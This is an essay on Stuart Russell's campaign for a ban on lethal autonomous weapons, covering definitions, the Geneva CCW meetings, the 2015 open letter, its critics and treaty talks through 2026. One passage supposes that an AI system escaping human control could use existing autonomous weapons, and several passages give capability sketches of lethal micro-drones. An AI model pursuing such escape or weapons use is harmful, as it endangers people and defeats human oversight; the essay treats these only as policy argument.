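# Stuart Russell's campaign against lethal autonomous weapons, 2015–2017

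## How Russell came to the question of autonomous weapons

Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and the co-author, with Peter Norvig, of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook on AI. Between 2015 and 2017 he campaigned for an international treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, which the press usually calls "killer robots". He argued for the ban to diplomats at a United Nations meeting in Geneva in April 2015, helped launch an open letter from AI researchers that July, and released a short film called "Slaughterbots" in November 2017. Russell is also known for a different warning, that humans may one day lose control of machines more capable than themselves. Newspapers helped blur the two by illustrating stories about weapons with pictures of the robot from the *Terminator* films.

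### What the term covers

A lethal autonomous weapon selects and attacks human targets without further human intervention after a person sets its mission and launches it.

To an AI researcher, the autonomy of these weapons is of an ordinary sort. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an essay for Issues in Science and Technology (2022), Russell compares it with that of a chess program. Programmers write the program and somebody presses the start button, but no human picks the moves. The program very soon reaches positions that nobody has seen before, and it works out from the board where to move and which pieces to capture. An autonomous weapon similarly uses the view from its camera to choose targets, which requires neither consciousness nor malice. The person who launched it did not have that view, and so did not choose the target in any ordinary sense.

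Remotely piloted drones fall outside the definition because a human operator flies them and decides when to fire. Russell also excludes missile defences because, although autonomous, they target missiles. He does not object to military AI in general. For example, he accepts that better detection of surprise attacks could do good, and he thinks scientists have some obligation to help people who are willing to die to protect them.

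Official definitions differ slightly from Russell's. Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial killings, wrote in his *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013) of robots that "select and engage targets" with no further human involvement. He noted that the US Department of Defense and Human Rights Watch both endorsed that definition. The Pentagon's version appears in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, dated 21 November 2012. "Targets" here need not be people, so the definition could cover the missile defences that Russell leaves out.

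Russell explained to a House of Lords committee, in evidence for the UK Parliament's *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems* (2023), that the British government reserved the word "autonomous" for machines that can accept "higher-level intent" and called most of what other countries mean by the term merely automated. He complained that under this definition, a government could renounce autonomous weapons while giving up only weapons that may never exist.

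### The law and the negotiating table

International humanitarian law already governs every weapon, and three of its rules matter most here. Distinction forbids attacks on civilians and the use of weapons that cannot distinguish civilians from fighters. Proportionality requires commanders to weigh an attack's expected harm to civilians against its military advantage before launching it. Necessity permits only the force needed for a legitimate military aim.

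Heyns thought robots might pass these tests in some settings and fail them in others. A frightened soldier may shoot at an unidentified figure to save his own life, whereas a robot could move closer and fire only when fired upon. But a robot might not recognise a surrendering soldier, or distinguish a civilian carrying a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes. Lawyers explain proportionality through notions such as "good faith" and "common sense", and Heyns left open whether anyone could turn those into software. He asked states to declare national moratoria while a high-level panel worked out a policy.

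Human Rights Watch had already gone further. On 19 November 2012, two days before the Pentagon's directive, it published a report with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, "Losing Humanity", and called for a treaty to prohibit the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. In its launch statement, Human Rights Watch (2012) maintained that such weapons could not distinguish adequately between soldiers and civilians, that they would feel no compassion, and that courts would struggle to hold a commander, programmer or manufacturer responsible for what they did. Many experts, it added, expected full autonomy within 20 to 30 years. (Russell's 2022 essay has this report following from a UN warning of 2013. The dates run the other way, and Heyns cites Human Rights Watch.)

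The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations coordinated by Human Rights Watch and seeking a pre-emptive ban, followed in April 2013, according to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*. States first discussed the subject in an international forum on 30 May, when Heyns presented his findings to the UN Human Rights Council, according to *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* by Article 36, a co-founder of the campaign.

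The discussion then moved to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty whose members meet in Geneva and can add protocols to it on particular kinds of weapon. One protocol bans blinding lasers. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, in *2015 CCW meeting on killer robots* (2015), called it a relevant precedent because states agreed on it before any army had fielded such lasers.

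The CCW's members decide by consensus, so a single government can stop a proposal that all the others support. They did agree in November 2013 to hold an informal meeting of experts the following May, and a year later they agreed to hold a second in April 2015, which Russell addressed.

Much of the discussion in Geneva has been about "meaningful human control", the standard that many states and campaigners want for any decision to attack. The word "meaningful" is meant to address borderline cases. Heyns describes a weapon with a human supervisor who can override it. If the machine decides in nanoseconds and the supervisor cannot see the information behind the decision, the power to override is of little use. How much time and information would make the control meaningful is still in dispute. Russell told Zeta Alpha, an AI company that interviewed him at a conference in The Hague in February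 2023, that there was a fair degree of consensus on the phrase. He said that the apparent consensus on autonomous weapons more generally "tends to evaporate" once one looks at the details.

### An email from Human Rights Watch

Russell already had some experience of arms control, having spent more than a decade on verification for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. A 2017 speaker's biography describes a new global seismic monitoring system that he was developing for the United Nations. Such systems detect nuclear tests among natural earth tremors. Russell later cited the test ban as a model because scientists, mainly American and Russian, had discussed how to verify it for two decades before the treaty came into existence in 1996.

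He also belonged to the Northern California committee of Human Rights Watch, which brought the issue of autonomous weapons to his attention. In February 2013 the organisation emailed him to ask for his support for its new campaign. It warned that robots might kill children playing with toy guns, and stressed that robots lack the compassion that can hold human soldiers back. Russell was puzzled that an organisation that had spent decades documenting human atrocities was now recommending human beings for their restraint.

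Russell has described his reply in at least two ways. In the Issues in Science and Technology essay, he writes that he got over his confusion and replied that a professional code of conduct for computer scientists could perhaps be a start, such as a rule against designing algorithms that can decide to kill humans. The proposal was modest, since it would bind a profession but not governments, and it rested on what Russell took to be plain decency.

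The reply Russell described to Zeta Alpha was much bolder. He recalled taking offence at the claim that robots could not tell civilians from fighters, which to an AI researcher was "sort of an insult", and betting that his field could solve the problem. The campaign made little sense to him. Then he thought about where the technology would go. He had bought his children inch-wide toy quadcopters in China for about $2.50 each, and he could imagine a lethal version. Since such a weapon would need no pilot, somebody could launch an enormous swarm of them. So he wrote back that he disagreed with the organisation's arguments, but that "we should put all our efforts into banning these kinds of weapons", because they would end up as weapons of mass destruction.

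Russell may have written twice, or the second account may attribute to one email a view that took him longer to reach. The little dated evidence leans toward the latter. In February 2014, a year after the email, Russell discussed autonomous weapons with GiveWell, a charity evaluator. According to GiveWell's notes, *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), he observed that engineers could easily modify existing drones to find and kill people by programmed criteria, and that a fully autonomous weapon needs only a combination of a few existing technologies. The notes do not mention swarms or mass destruction, but this is weak evidence, since the conversation was mostly about superintelligent systems and the notes are a summary. However, Russell's own essay also dates his thinking about the future evolution of the weapons to his preparations for Geneva in 2015, and both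 accounts of the email date from nine or ten years after it.

Human Rights Watch recruited Russell to the issue without persuading him of its main argument. He came to regard the emphasis on accidental targeting as a strategic mistake. An AI researcher had reason to think so, because an objection that rests on poor image recognition gets weaker as image recognition improves. And if the fear is deliberate massacre, an accurate weapon is more dangerous than an inaccurate one, because whoever launches it can choose the victims.

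But his early confidence covered only one of the three legal tests. In his evidence to the UK Parliament ten years later, Russell said that distinction resembles things AI researchers already test for, although the tests have to allow for deliberate trickery. Researchers had put faint markings on a small plastic turtle that led an algorithm to classify it as a rifle. He considered proportionality and necessity so dependent on the wider military situation that it would be very difficult to build a system that judged them reliably, or even to devise a laboratory test for one. On those two points, he ended up fairly close to the position of the organisation whose email had annoyed him.

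### Which concern came first

The dates do not fit very well with the idea that Russell's weapons campaign grew out of his fears about superintelligent machines, as a nearer and more manageable case of the same problem.

Russell was interested in the long-term effects of AI before he began working on autonomous weapons. In the late 1990s he ran a workshop called "The Big Picture", and he told GiveWell that it left him with the impression that most people in AI did not care to think about what major advances in the field would eventually do. At that point he was curious about the consequences but not yet raising a public alarm. By February 2014 he was warning that the risks of advanced AI needed immediate attention, and he sat on the advisory board of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. Russell says in Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* that he began work on weapons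 in 2013, which matches the email.

From then on the two subjects keep turning up together. The GiveWell conversation covered both. So did a newspaper article of May 2014 that Russell wrote with three physicists, Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, and that The Independent headed *Stephen Hawking*, after the best known of the four. It names autonomous weapons as the near-term danger, economic upheaval as the next, and then machines that repeatedly improve their own design until they outsmart everybody. (It also has the UN advocating a treaty to ban the weapons, which overstates what Heyns had asked for.)

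In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014, gathered AI researchers in Puerto Rico to discuss the field's long-term future. The institute would later host the open letter on weapons and pay for the film. The same year, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) set out a research agenda in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. Russell lectured on the future of AI to a packed room of physicists in March and spoke about weapons in Geneva in April. He then gave a public lecture in Cambridge on how to keep advanced AI beneficial, which Krakovna (2015) reported in *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI* on 1 June. The open letter came out eight weeks later.

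Russell's concerns about autonomous weapons and superintelligence developed in parallel but had different origins. A human rights organisation drew him into the weapons debate with a legal argument. His worry about superintelligence came from his own field, where researchers were reluctant to ask what success would mean. It is harder to tell which concern first led him to speak in public, and a one-year gap between an email and a set of interview notes is weak evidence either way.

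### Obedient machines and uncontrollable ones

Autonomous weapons and the long-term risk from AI are quite different problems. An autonomous weapon that works properly does what its owner wants, and the harm comes from the owner, who can launch as many as he can afford. In the long-term case, nobody wants the harm. It occurs because designers give a very capable machine an objective that fails to capture what people value, and the machine pursues it past the point where anyone can stop it. Russell and his co-authors wrote in The Independent that the near-term effects of AI depend on who controls it, while its long-term effects depend on whether it can be controlled.

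Solving one problem may therefore do nothing for the other. If researchers learned to make machines perfectly obedient, they would remove the second danger but leave warlords with more reliable weapons. A treaty against small armed quadcopters would do little to restrain a superhuman system, which, according to the same article, might develop weapons that humans cannot even understand. Russell wants a ban on autonomous weapons, with controls on mass production. For the long-term problem, he suggested to GiveWell that about a dozen researchers go on retreat for a week or two to work out a technical framework, because the subject did not yet have one.

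Russell took a long view of both AI and autonomous weapons. At "The Big Picture" he wanted his colleagues to consider where AI was heading. In Geneva in April 2015 he criticised the diplomats for looking only at the next few weapons, and told them to ask about the end point of the arms race. The New Atlantis (2015) reports that he then linked the two concerns directly, asking whether, "given long-term concerns about the controllability of artificial intelligence", humanity should begin by arming it. The correspondent attended the meeting and also spoke there for a group that urged states to consider prohibition.

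The case for a ban does not depend on this argument. It persuades only people who already suspect that AI may be hard to control, and many AI researchers in 2015 did not. Those who dismiss that suspicion still have good reason to fear a small group controlling a million obedient weapons. For those who share it, the argument has some force, because an AI system that escaped human control could use an existing stock of weapons that fire without human consent instead of having to make its own.

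According to The New Atlantis, China's opening statement at the same meeting called autonomous weapons a threat to humanity and noted the warnings of Russell and Hawking about superintelligent AI. Before the Lords committee in 2023, Russell kept the two subjects separate. He argued against the weapons on the grounds of price, numbers and proliferation, and discussed the loss of human control only near the end, when members asked about public opinion and about AI as a whole.

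## What Russell told the UN meetings in Geneva, and what followed

In April 2015, representatives of 90 countries met in Geneva for a week for the CCW's second informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons. Russell spoke on the first afternoon, Monday the 13th, in a session on technical issues. According to the programme of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the other speakers in the session were Andrea Omicini, an Italian computer scientist, and Paul Scharre, one of the architects of the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons.

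Russell recalls in Issues in Science and Technology that his three jobs were to clear up confusion about the word "autonomy", assess whether anyone could build the weapons, and weigh their pros and cons. On 28 May he made much the same case to fellow scientists in a short comment for the journal Nature.

### From spare parts to swarms

Mary Wareham, who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, wrote in *Report on Activities* (2015) that Russell called the definition of autonomy "straight-forward" and saw no reason for it to hold up an agreement. He added that an inspector should be able to examine a weapon's software or hardware and decide whether it allows for meaningful human control. This second claim is bolder, because the weapon's owner could delete a step for human approval from the code after the inspection.

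Human Rights Watch estimated that autonomous weapons would be feasible in 20 to 30 years, and a group of 20 Nobel Peace Prize winners agreed. Russell's colleagues in robotics said "18 months, tops", and he sided with them. He found that each part such a weapon needs already existed. Quadcopters came in sizes from 3 centimetres to a metre, and formations of them had flown through narrow windows and regrouped inside buildings. Self-driving cars could track pedestrians on video. Programs that played multiplayer video games made roughly the kind of tactical decisions a weapon would need, and Israel's Harpy 2 missile carried a 51-pound explosive. In Nature he wrote that the components only needed combining, and that deployment was feasible within years, not decades.

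He also told the diplomats that computers had reached human level at recognising faces and a thousand categories of object, and could do it in milliseconds. Those results came from tests on photographs. A battlefield has smoke, camouflage and people trying to fool the camera, so making the technology work there would still take a good deal of engineering.

Russell then argued that physics, not AI, would limit what the weapons could do. A flying robot has to trade range, speed and payload against each other. A smaller one manoeuvres better and is harder to shoot down, but it cannot fly as far or lift as much. He reckoned that it would need to lift about a gram, since a shaped charge of that weight could pierce a skull. If the charge could not, the drone could aim for the eyes. The New Atlantis reports that he dismissed the Terminator robot as "embarrassingly slow, inaccurate, and ineffective"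 by comparison.

This is why Russell wanted the diplomats to judge the end point of the arms race instead of the first weapons. Waiting to regulate each new weapon as it appeared would be reasonable if software were the lasting constraint, but if the software's faults are temporary, states should consider the most capable weapon that batteries and explosives will allow.

Russell later described that weapon as a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish, carrying three grams of explosive, and said a shipping container could hold a million of them. A million would just about fit. A 40-foot container holds roughly 67 cubic metres, which leaves each weapon 67 cubic centimetres, or a cube about four centimetres on a side. The explosive for all of them would weigh three tonnes.

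Russell classes small autonomous weapons as weapons of mass destruction because of a property he calls scalability. A million remotely piloted drones would need something like a million operators to attack at once, but autonomous weapons need no operators, so a few people can launch as many as they can buy. The weapons would also be selective. Their owner could program a swarm to kill every male between 12 and 60 in a city, or every member of a religious group, and leave the buildings standing. A swarm attack can also grow from ten deaths to a hundred thousand without crossing an obvious line like the first nuclear explosion of a war.

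Russell admits that the scenario is speculative. His point about physics also counts against it somewhat. Drones that small cannot fly far, so somebody would have to get the container close to the city.

### Why he appealed to self-interest

Russell doubted that moral arguments would persuade governments that distrusted one another's morals, so he hoped to show the major powers that cheap weapons of mass destruction would make them less safe. A country with expensive aircraft carriers and few rivals has the most to lose when a small group can buy comparable killing power.

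Russell cited the ban on biological weapons as a precedent. In 1966 American biologists and chemists wrote to President Johnson that such weapons, once perfected, would become a cheap and widespread means of mass extermination. Johnson's successor, Richard Nixon, came to agree that biological weapons would reduce American security and renounced them in 1969. Britain then helped start the negotiations that led to the Biological Weapons Convention.

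The comparison with biological weapons is good on price but weaker on usefulness. Germs spread unpredictably and can infect the army that releases them, so generals lost little by giving them up. The quadcopters Russell described would kill only the people their owner selects, which makes them more frightening than germs but also more tempting to keep.

### The arithmetic of sending three

Russell considers a weapon easier to design than a self-driving car, because the car must not make mistakes, whereas a weapon that works 80% of the time is good enough for an army. An army that wants a higher success rate can send three weapons. If each fails 20% of the time and the failures are independent, all three fail 0.8% of the time, so at least one succeeds 99.2% of the time.

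The failures may well not be independent. A jammer that blinds one drone will probably blind the two beside it, and three copies of the same program will make the same mistake about the same mannequin. If shared causes account for half of the failures, one attack in ten fails completely. In the other nine attacks, each drone fails one time in nine, which keeps its overall success rate at 80%, and all three fail about once in 729. The chance that at least one drone gets through is then 89.9%, and even a hundred drones would not raise it above 90%. If all failures are shared, three drones are no better than one.

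The calculation also ignores what happens when a drone fails. If failures are independent, the chance that at least one of the three drones fails is 1 − 0.8³, or 48.8%. This hardly matters if a failed drone flies into a wall, but if it kills a bystander, sending three increases the risk. Russell's argument therefore shows that unreliable weapons can be effective. That is enough for a warning about people who do not care whom else they kill, but it would not reassure a military lawyer concerned about harm to bystanders.

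### Scharre's alternative to a ban

Scharre, who had left the Pentagon for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, presented autonomy as more complicated than Russell did. The text of his talk, CNAS's *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), opens with three dimensions of autonomy, the first of which is the relationship between human and machine. When a human is "in the loop", the machine stops and waits for approval. When a human is "on the loop", the machine continues without waiting while the human supervises. States could therefore draw the line in several places, and even those that agreed with Russell's definition could disagree about whether it covered supervised weapons.

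He took the dangers seriously. He wanted humans involved as a "moral agent" and as a "human fuse" in case the machine went wrong. He accepted that countries would keep their algorithms secret, so no army would know how its opponent's weapons would respond to its own. He proposed that states negotiate "rules of the road" and "firebreaks". The New Atlantis's correspondent, who attended for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, asked whether such talks would do as much to legalise killer robots as to make them safe.

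The next day CNAS, Scharre's think tank, raised what is probably the hardest problem for a ban. Its *Statement to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons on Technical Issues* (2015) predicts that some states would go on developing the weapons even if a ban largely succeeded. If, as Russell argues, anyone can combine the parts, they can also do it in secret, which makes the problem worse. Controls on mass production, which he also wants, would help with part of the problem, because building a million drones takes factories and suppliers, which are harder to hide than a small workshop assembling a few dozen.

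### Civilians and weapons reviews

Russell thought the most serious argument for autonomous weapons was that they could protect civilians. American and British delegations have generally argued at the CCW that machines can identify targets faster and more accurately than people and so spare bystanders. Israel told the 2015 meeting that "prudent employment" of the weapons might even promote compliance with humanitarian law.

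Russell replied that this assumes armies will use autonomous weapons much as they use drones now. The number of civilians killed depends on the number of attacks as well as on the harm from each. If a new weapon halves the deaths per attack but armies attack three times as often, civilian deaths rise by half. They could rise much further if other people get hold of the weapons and choose civilians as targets. This does not prove that the Americans and British are wrong about their own forces. It does show that their forces are a poor guide to what everyone else would do. (Russell had less patience with the hope that robot armies would fight each other and spare the soldiers. If that were possible, he wrote, countries could settle wars by playing tiddlywinks.)

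He later criticized both sides for dwelling on accuracy, because it drew attention away from the larger questions of who would own the weapons and how many they would have.

Canada, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States pointed instead to weapons reviews. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check the legality of new weapons. Two of the three legal experts who spoke on the Wednesday, William Boothby and Eric Talbot Jensen, argued that these reviews and existing law were sufficient. The third, Kathleen Lawand of the Red Cross, supported reviews but worried that countries would apply the law inconsistently. India wondered how a government would know when gradual upgrades had turned an old weapon into a new one that needed a review. In a statement that week, Human Rights Watch (2015) called serious reviews desirable but "clearly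 not nearly enough".

Russell's argument suggests a further difficulty with weapons reviews. The American delegation said its reviewers ask whether a weapon causes superfluous injury, whether it is indiscriminate, and whether some existing rule prohibits it. A tiny quadcopter that reliably kills the one person its owner has picked could pass all three tests even if a million were built, because reviewers assess the weapon itself and not the quantity, which was Russell's concern.

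### How the states responded

Several governments liked what they heard. Cuba, Ecuador and Pakistan already wanted a ban, and Bolivia, Ghana and Palestine supported one for the first time that week. Russell found himself "extremely popular" with the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela. (Venezuela is missing from Wareham's list of the 58 countries that had spoken publicly on the subject, so its ambassador presumably congratulated him in private.)

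The Americans and British were less pleased. Russell suspects that they wanted to stay ahead of any enemy that might develop such weapons. If so, they had considered their self-interest and reached the opposite conclusion from his. No country said that it was pursuing fully autonomous weapons, but the United States and Israel explicitly kept the option open. Britain opposed new law, even though it said that it had no intention of developing such weapons and that they "may never exist".

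China's position was less clear. Its opening statement, which cited Russell's warnings before he spoke, called "cold-blooded killing" by machines worrisome and said precautions were preferable to dealing with the aftermath. By Wednesday China was more guarded. Russell had asked the meeting to reason ahead about whether the weapons would be conventional weapons or weapons of mass destruction, but China said nobody could yet conclude this because nobody knew what the weapons would look like.

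A representative of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control asked Russell where AI researchers stood. He answered that they were forming a position because silence would put their reputation at risk. He told researchers in Nature that doing nothing was a vote for continued development, and the open letter followed in July.

### The formal talks and the partial ban

After a third informal meeting in 2016, the CCW moved the subject to a formal Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in November 2017. Russell writes that he has given several presentations at the United Nations, but he describes only the one in 2015 and the one at this meeting, where "Slaughterbots" premiered. The Russian ambassador angrily asked him why they were discussing science fiction, saying such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. His estimate, which he used as a reason not to act, was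 close to the one Human Rights Watch had used to launch its campaign.

Scharre, speaking to the same group that week, no longer left much room for that objection. In *Remarks by Paul Scharre to the United Nations Group of Governmental Experts* (2017), he said that autonomous weapons were already possible for simple missions, though no nation had said it would build them. Because the technology kept changing, he advised states to focus on why they wanted a human involved in the use of force. He cared less about whether they called that involvement meaningful, appropriate or necessary.

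The group met for years without starting treaty negotiations. In December 2021, countries again agreed only to keep talking, according to Reuters' *U.N. talks adjourn without deal to regulate 'killer robots'* (2021). Russell blamed the American and Russian governments, which he said had some support from Britain, Israel and Australia. The United States had proposed a non-binding code of conduct.

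By then Russell had begun to consider a more limited ban. In late 2019 the physicist Max Tegmark invited supporters and opponents of the weapons to his house in Boston. After making no progress for a while, they discussed banning only small weapons, with states setting a minimum weight and a minimum explosive payload. The model was the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding projectiles below 400 grams after a Russian engineer had invented a musket ball that blew up inside the body.

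If the minimum weight were ten kilograms, a container that can carry 26 tonnes would hold at most 2,600 weapons instead of a million. The major powers could keep their autonomous submarines, tanks and aircraft, so they would have less reason to refuse.

Russell thinks such an agreement would be better than nothing but far from ideal. Countries would be conceding that machines may decide whom to kill, and manufacturers would press for ever lower weight limits. He also expects a black market. He thinks the bans on chemical and biological weapons succeeded partly because they were morally simple, which a table of permitted weights would not be.

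Robert Trager, a political scientist, has argued for non-proliferation instead of a ban. Countries with the weapons could keep theirs but would try to stop them from spreading. Major powers should find this easier to accept. But it suits large, complicated systems better than Russell's quadcopter, whose parts are already sold worldwide. Countries without the weapons would also have to accept a permanent disadvantage.

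### From "elements" to an "instrument"

In 2023 the CCW's members asked the expert group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The group could draft the contents of a possible agreement without deciding whether it would be binding. The Netherlands chaired the work and revised a draft from session to session. In September 2025, 42 countries called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did.

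Other states opened a second route through the UN General Assembly. On 2 December 2024, the Assembly called for informal talks in New York in 2025, according to Klare's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* (2024).

The expert group finished its report in the early hours of 5 September 2026. Human Rights Watch (2026) considered it "significantly watered down". The text defines lethal autonomous weapons and affirms the need for meaningful human control. But campaigners quoted in World Radio Switzerland's *New global accord close to being finalised* complained that it does not go far enough on weapons designed to strike people directly. The partial ban would have covered those weapons.

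In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations on a new protocol, all in 2027 (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee at the CCW's review conference in November, suggested a slower timetable of 15 days in 2027 and 15 in 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026).

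The review conference ran overnight until shortly before 5 a.m. on Saturday, 21 November. Its members agreed "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument on autonomous weapons, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) gives 2028 as the target date and adds that the agreement leaves open whether the measures will be legally binding. Since 2023, states have moved from listing the elements of an instrument to drafting one, but any one of the CCW's 128 members can block the result.

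Accounts differ on who was most responsible for the compromise. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia had filibustered while the Americans looked for a statement that everyone could accept. The Swiss report reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) lists the United States among the opponents of a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. The Americans had wanted five years. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who had worked on the treaties against cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, replied that states can negotiate a treaty in 15 months. China, which had been guarded in 2015, was among the countries that expressed support for a new protocol or at least willingness to accept one.

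The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador had chaired the conference, welcomed "a significant step forward". The Red Cross regretted that there was no clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules (ICRC, 2026). In the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), Tegmark called the agreement empty and urged frustrated governments to take the issue to another assembly. Russell had written in 2022 that the diplomacy would inevitably move to the UN General Assembly, where countries vote and none has a veto.

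## The 2015 open letter and the dispute over a ban

Russell writes in Issues in Science and Technology that, after the Geneva meeting, the treaty's supporters in AI realised they would need more than PowerPoint presentations. The open letter was his idea, according to NPR (2015). Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales in Sydney, helped to launch it and dealt with the press. Max Tegmark's Future of Life Institute hosted the text and checked the signatures. The organisers had invited colleagues to sign before publication, so the letter already had many signatures when Russell and Walsh announced it on 28 July 2015 at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Buenos Aires.

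### Who signed

Over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and more than 11,000 other people had signed the letter at its launch, according to Tegmark's *Open letter on AI weapons* (2015). The updated version of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015) reports that 3,037 researchers had signed by 15 January 2016. Russell's 2022 essay gives totals of 4,667 researchers and nearly 27,000 others.

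Newspapers focused on Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Steve Wozniak, none of whom was an AI researcher. But the signatories also included Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and 21 of his staff, 14 current or past presidents of AI and robotics associations, Yann LeCun of Facebook, and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal. Popular Science's *A Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Is Inevitable* reports that LeCun and Bengio had earlier told its writer that they considered alarm about AI largely irrelevant and bad for the field. They evidently viewed autonomous weapons differently.

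*Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2016) describes the Future of Life Institute's checks for confirming that a person really signed. Nobody counted the researchers who read the letter and declined, so the signatures do not show what share of the field agreed. Signing also did not commit anyone to anything. Russell told Communications of the ACM that a signatory could consistently argue for a ban while developing AI weapons, for example to defend a country against a larger enemy's AI attack. AI researchers are good judges of whether engineers can build a weapon, but they have no special knowledge of whether governments will race to do so.

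### The argument and its weak points

In the 437-word letter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), the signatories argue that autonomous weapons are feasible "within years, not decades" and that a global arms race is "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushes ahead with them. Because the weapons need no rare raw materials, the signatories expect them to become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" and reach terrorists, dictators and warlords through the black market. They also warn that the public may turn against AI as a whole and lose its benefits. They therefore call for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control".

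The most detailed criticism was *On the Autonomy and Threat of "Killer Robots"* (2018), by the French researchers Ganascia and Tessier and the American philosopher Powers. They doubted that the weapons were close. They argued that a machine can detect that a target is moving without AI, but that recognising a person who resembles a sketch and is trying to hide is much harder. If people cannot tell child soldiers from children playing at war in a photograph, they argued, nobody can label the pictures a machine would have to learn from.

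Russell and Walsh both pointed to a sentry robot in the demilitarised zone between the Koreas. Russell told NPR that it could track a person two miles away and kill him accurately with a rifle, and that somebody only had to flip a switch to let it do so without human approval. But hardly anyone is supposed to be in the zone, so the robot has little need to tell people apart. By 2015 engineers could build a machine that shot anyone who entered an area, but nobody had shown one that could reliably pick out a fighter in a crowd.

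Ganascia and colleagues also objected to the claim that the weapons would be "ideal" for killing a particular ethnic group, on the grounds that people who wage dirty wars may not care much about precision. But this weakens their own case on feasibility, because people who do not care whom they kill could use the weapons without waiting for better software.

Their cleverest objection concerns the arms race. They thought a push by one major power would probably start one, and that the weapons might become as common as Kalashnikovs, but they doubted that both would happen. Nuclear weapons started an arms race but stayed in the hands of a few countries. A weapon that only a great power can afford to develop would presumably not reach warlords.

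This overlooks the difference between developing software and copying it. The first working version may cost a great deal and the next million copies almost nothing. Ganascia and colleagues partly concede this, and add that civilian technology companies are now ahead of military ones. That helps explain how an arms race could end in cheap weapons, but it creates another problem for the signatories. If civilian companies develop most of the technology anyway, the weapons could spread even if every major power holds back.

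They were also unconvinced by the comparison with gunpowder and nuclear weapons, which had greatly increased firepower. Autonomy, they wrote, only increases the distance between the soldier and the target. Russell had a good answer, which was central to his case in Geneva: autonomous weapons are scalable because they don't need human operators. But the letter mentions only that they can be mass-produced, not that they can work without operators.

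One writer who declined to sign the letter addressed the backlash in The Conversation's *AI researchers should not retreat from battlefield robots*, arguing that if military work tarnishes a field, AI was "born tarnished", because Alan Turing had worked on codebreaking at Bletchley Park. Codebreaking did not turn the public against computers, but robots that hunt people might. Russell told NPR that people would find the idea "repulsive".

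### What "offensive" and "meaningful" leave open

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wanted to prohibit all fully autonomous weapons. The signatories asked for a ban only on "offensive" ones, which exempted systems such as Phalanx, a naval gun that shoots down incoming missiles. The writer who declined to sign suspected they had made this exemption for political reasons, since NATO members, Israel, Japan and others had spent billions on such systems and would not give them up.

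The letter's word "offensive" does not fit Russell's own definition very well. He exempts missile defences because they do not kill anyone, whereas the letter exempts weapons used for defence. The Korean sentry robot kills people but guards a border, so a ban on offensive weapons might well not cover it, even though it was the example he and Walsh used to show that the danger was real.

In another hard case, from Popular Science, a country might build drones that attack only other drones, which sounds purely defensive. But if these drones found enemy drones in a crowd of civilians, they might dive in and explode before a human could approve the targets.

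The phrase "meaningful human control" was no clearer. Heather Roff, a political scientist at the University of Denver who signed the letter, told Popular Science that everyone liked the sound of the phrase but the question was what it meant. On 1 July 2015, four weeks before publishing the letter, the Future of Life Institute had approved a $104,000 grant for her and the campaign group Article 36 to study the phrase's meaning, on which the letter depended.

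Signatories could therefore interpret the phrase quite differently. George Dvorsky, who had signed, wrote in Gizmodo's *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat* that he was worried about machines more intelligent than humans fighting one another too fast for people to follow. Russell was worried about quadcopters with the intelligence of a chess program. An open letter can cover both concerns, but a treaty has to specify which weapons manufacturers may not sell.

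### The critics and the replies

Evan Ackerman, an editor at the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, argued that no ban could stop people from building armed robots. Companies want delivery drones that fly further, carry more and need less supervision, and armies want the same capabilities. Vice's *Or Maybe We Shouldn't Ban Killer Robots*, which quotes him at length, concedes the point but adds that futility is not really an argument against a ban. The legal scholar Ian Kerr, in *A ban on killer robots is the ethical choice*, answered that the question was about morality, not effectiveness.

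Kerr's answer concedes too much, because the letter is mostly about consequences. If a ban had no effect on the black market, the signatories would lose most of their reasons for wanting one. A better reply is that a ban only has to stop mass production, even if some hobbyists still fit drones with explosives.

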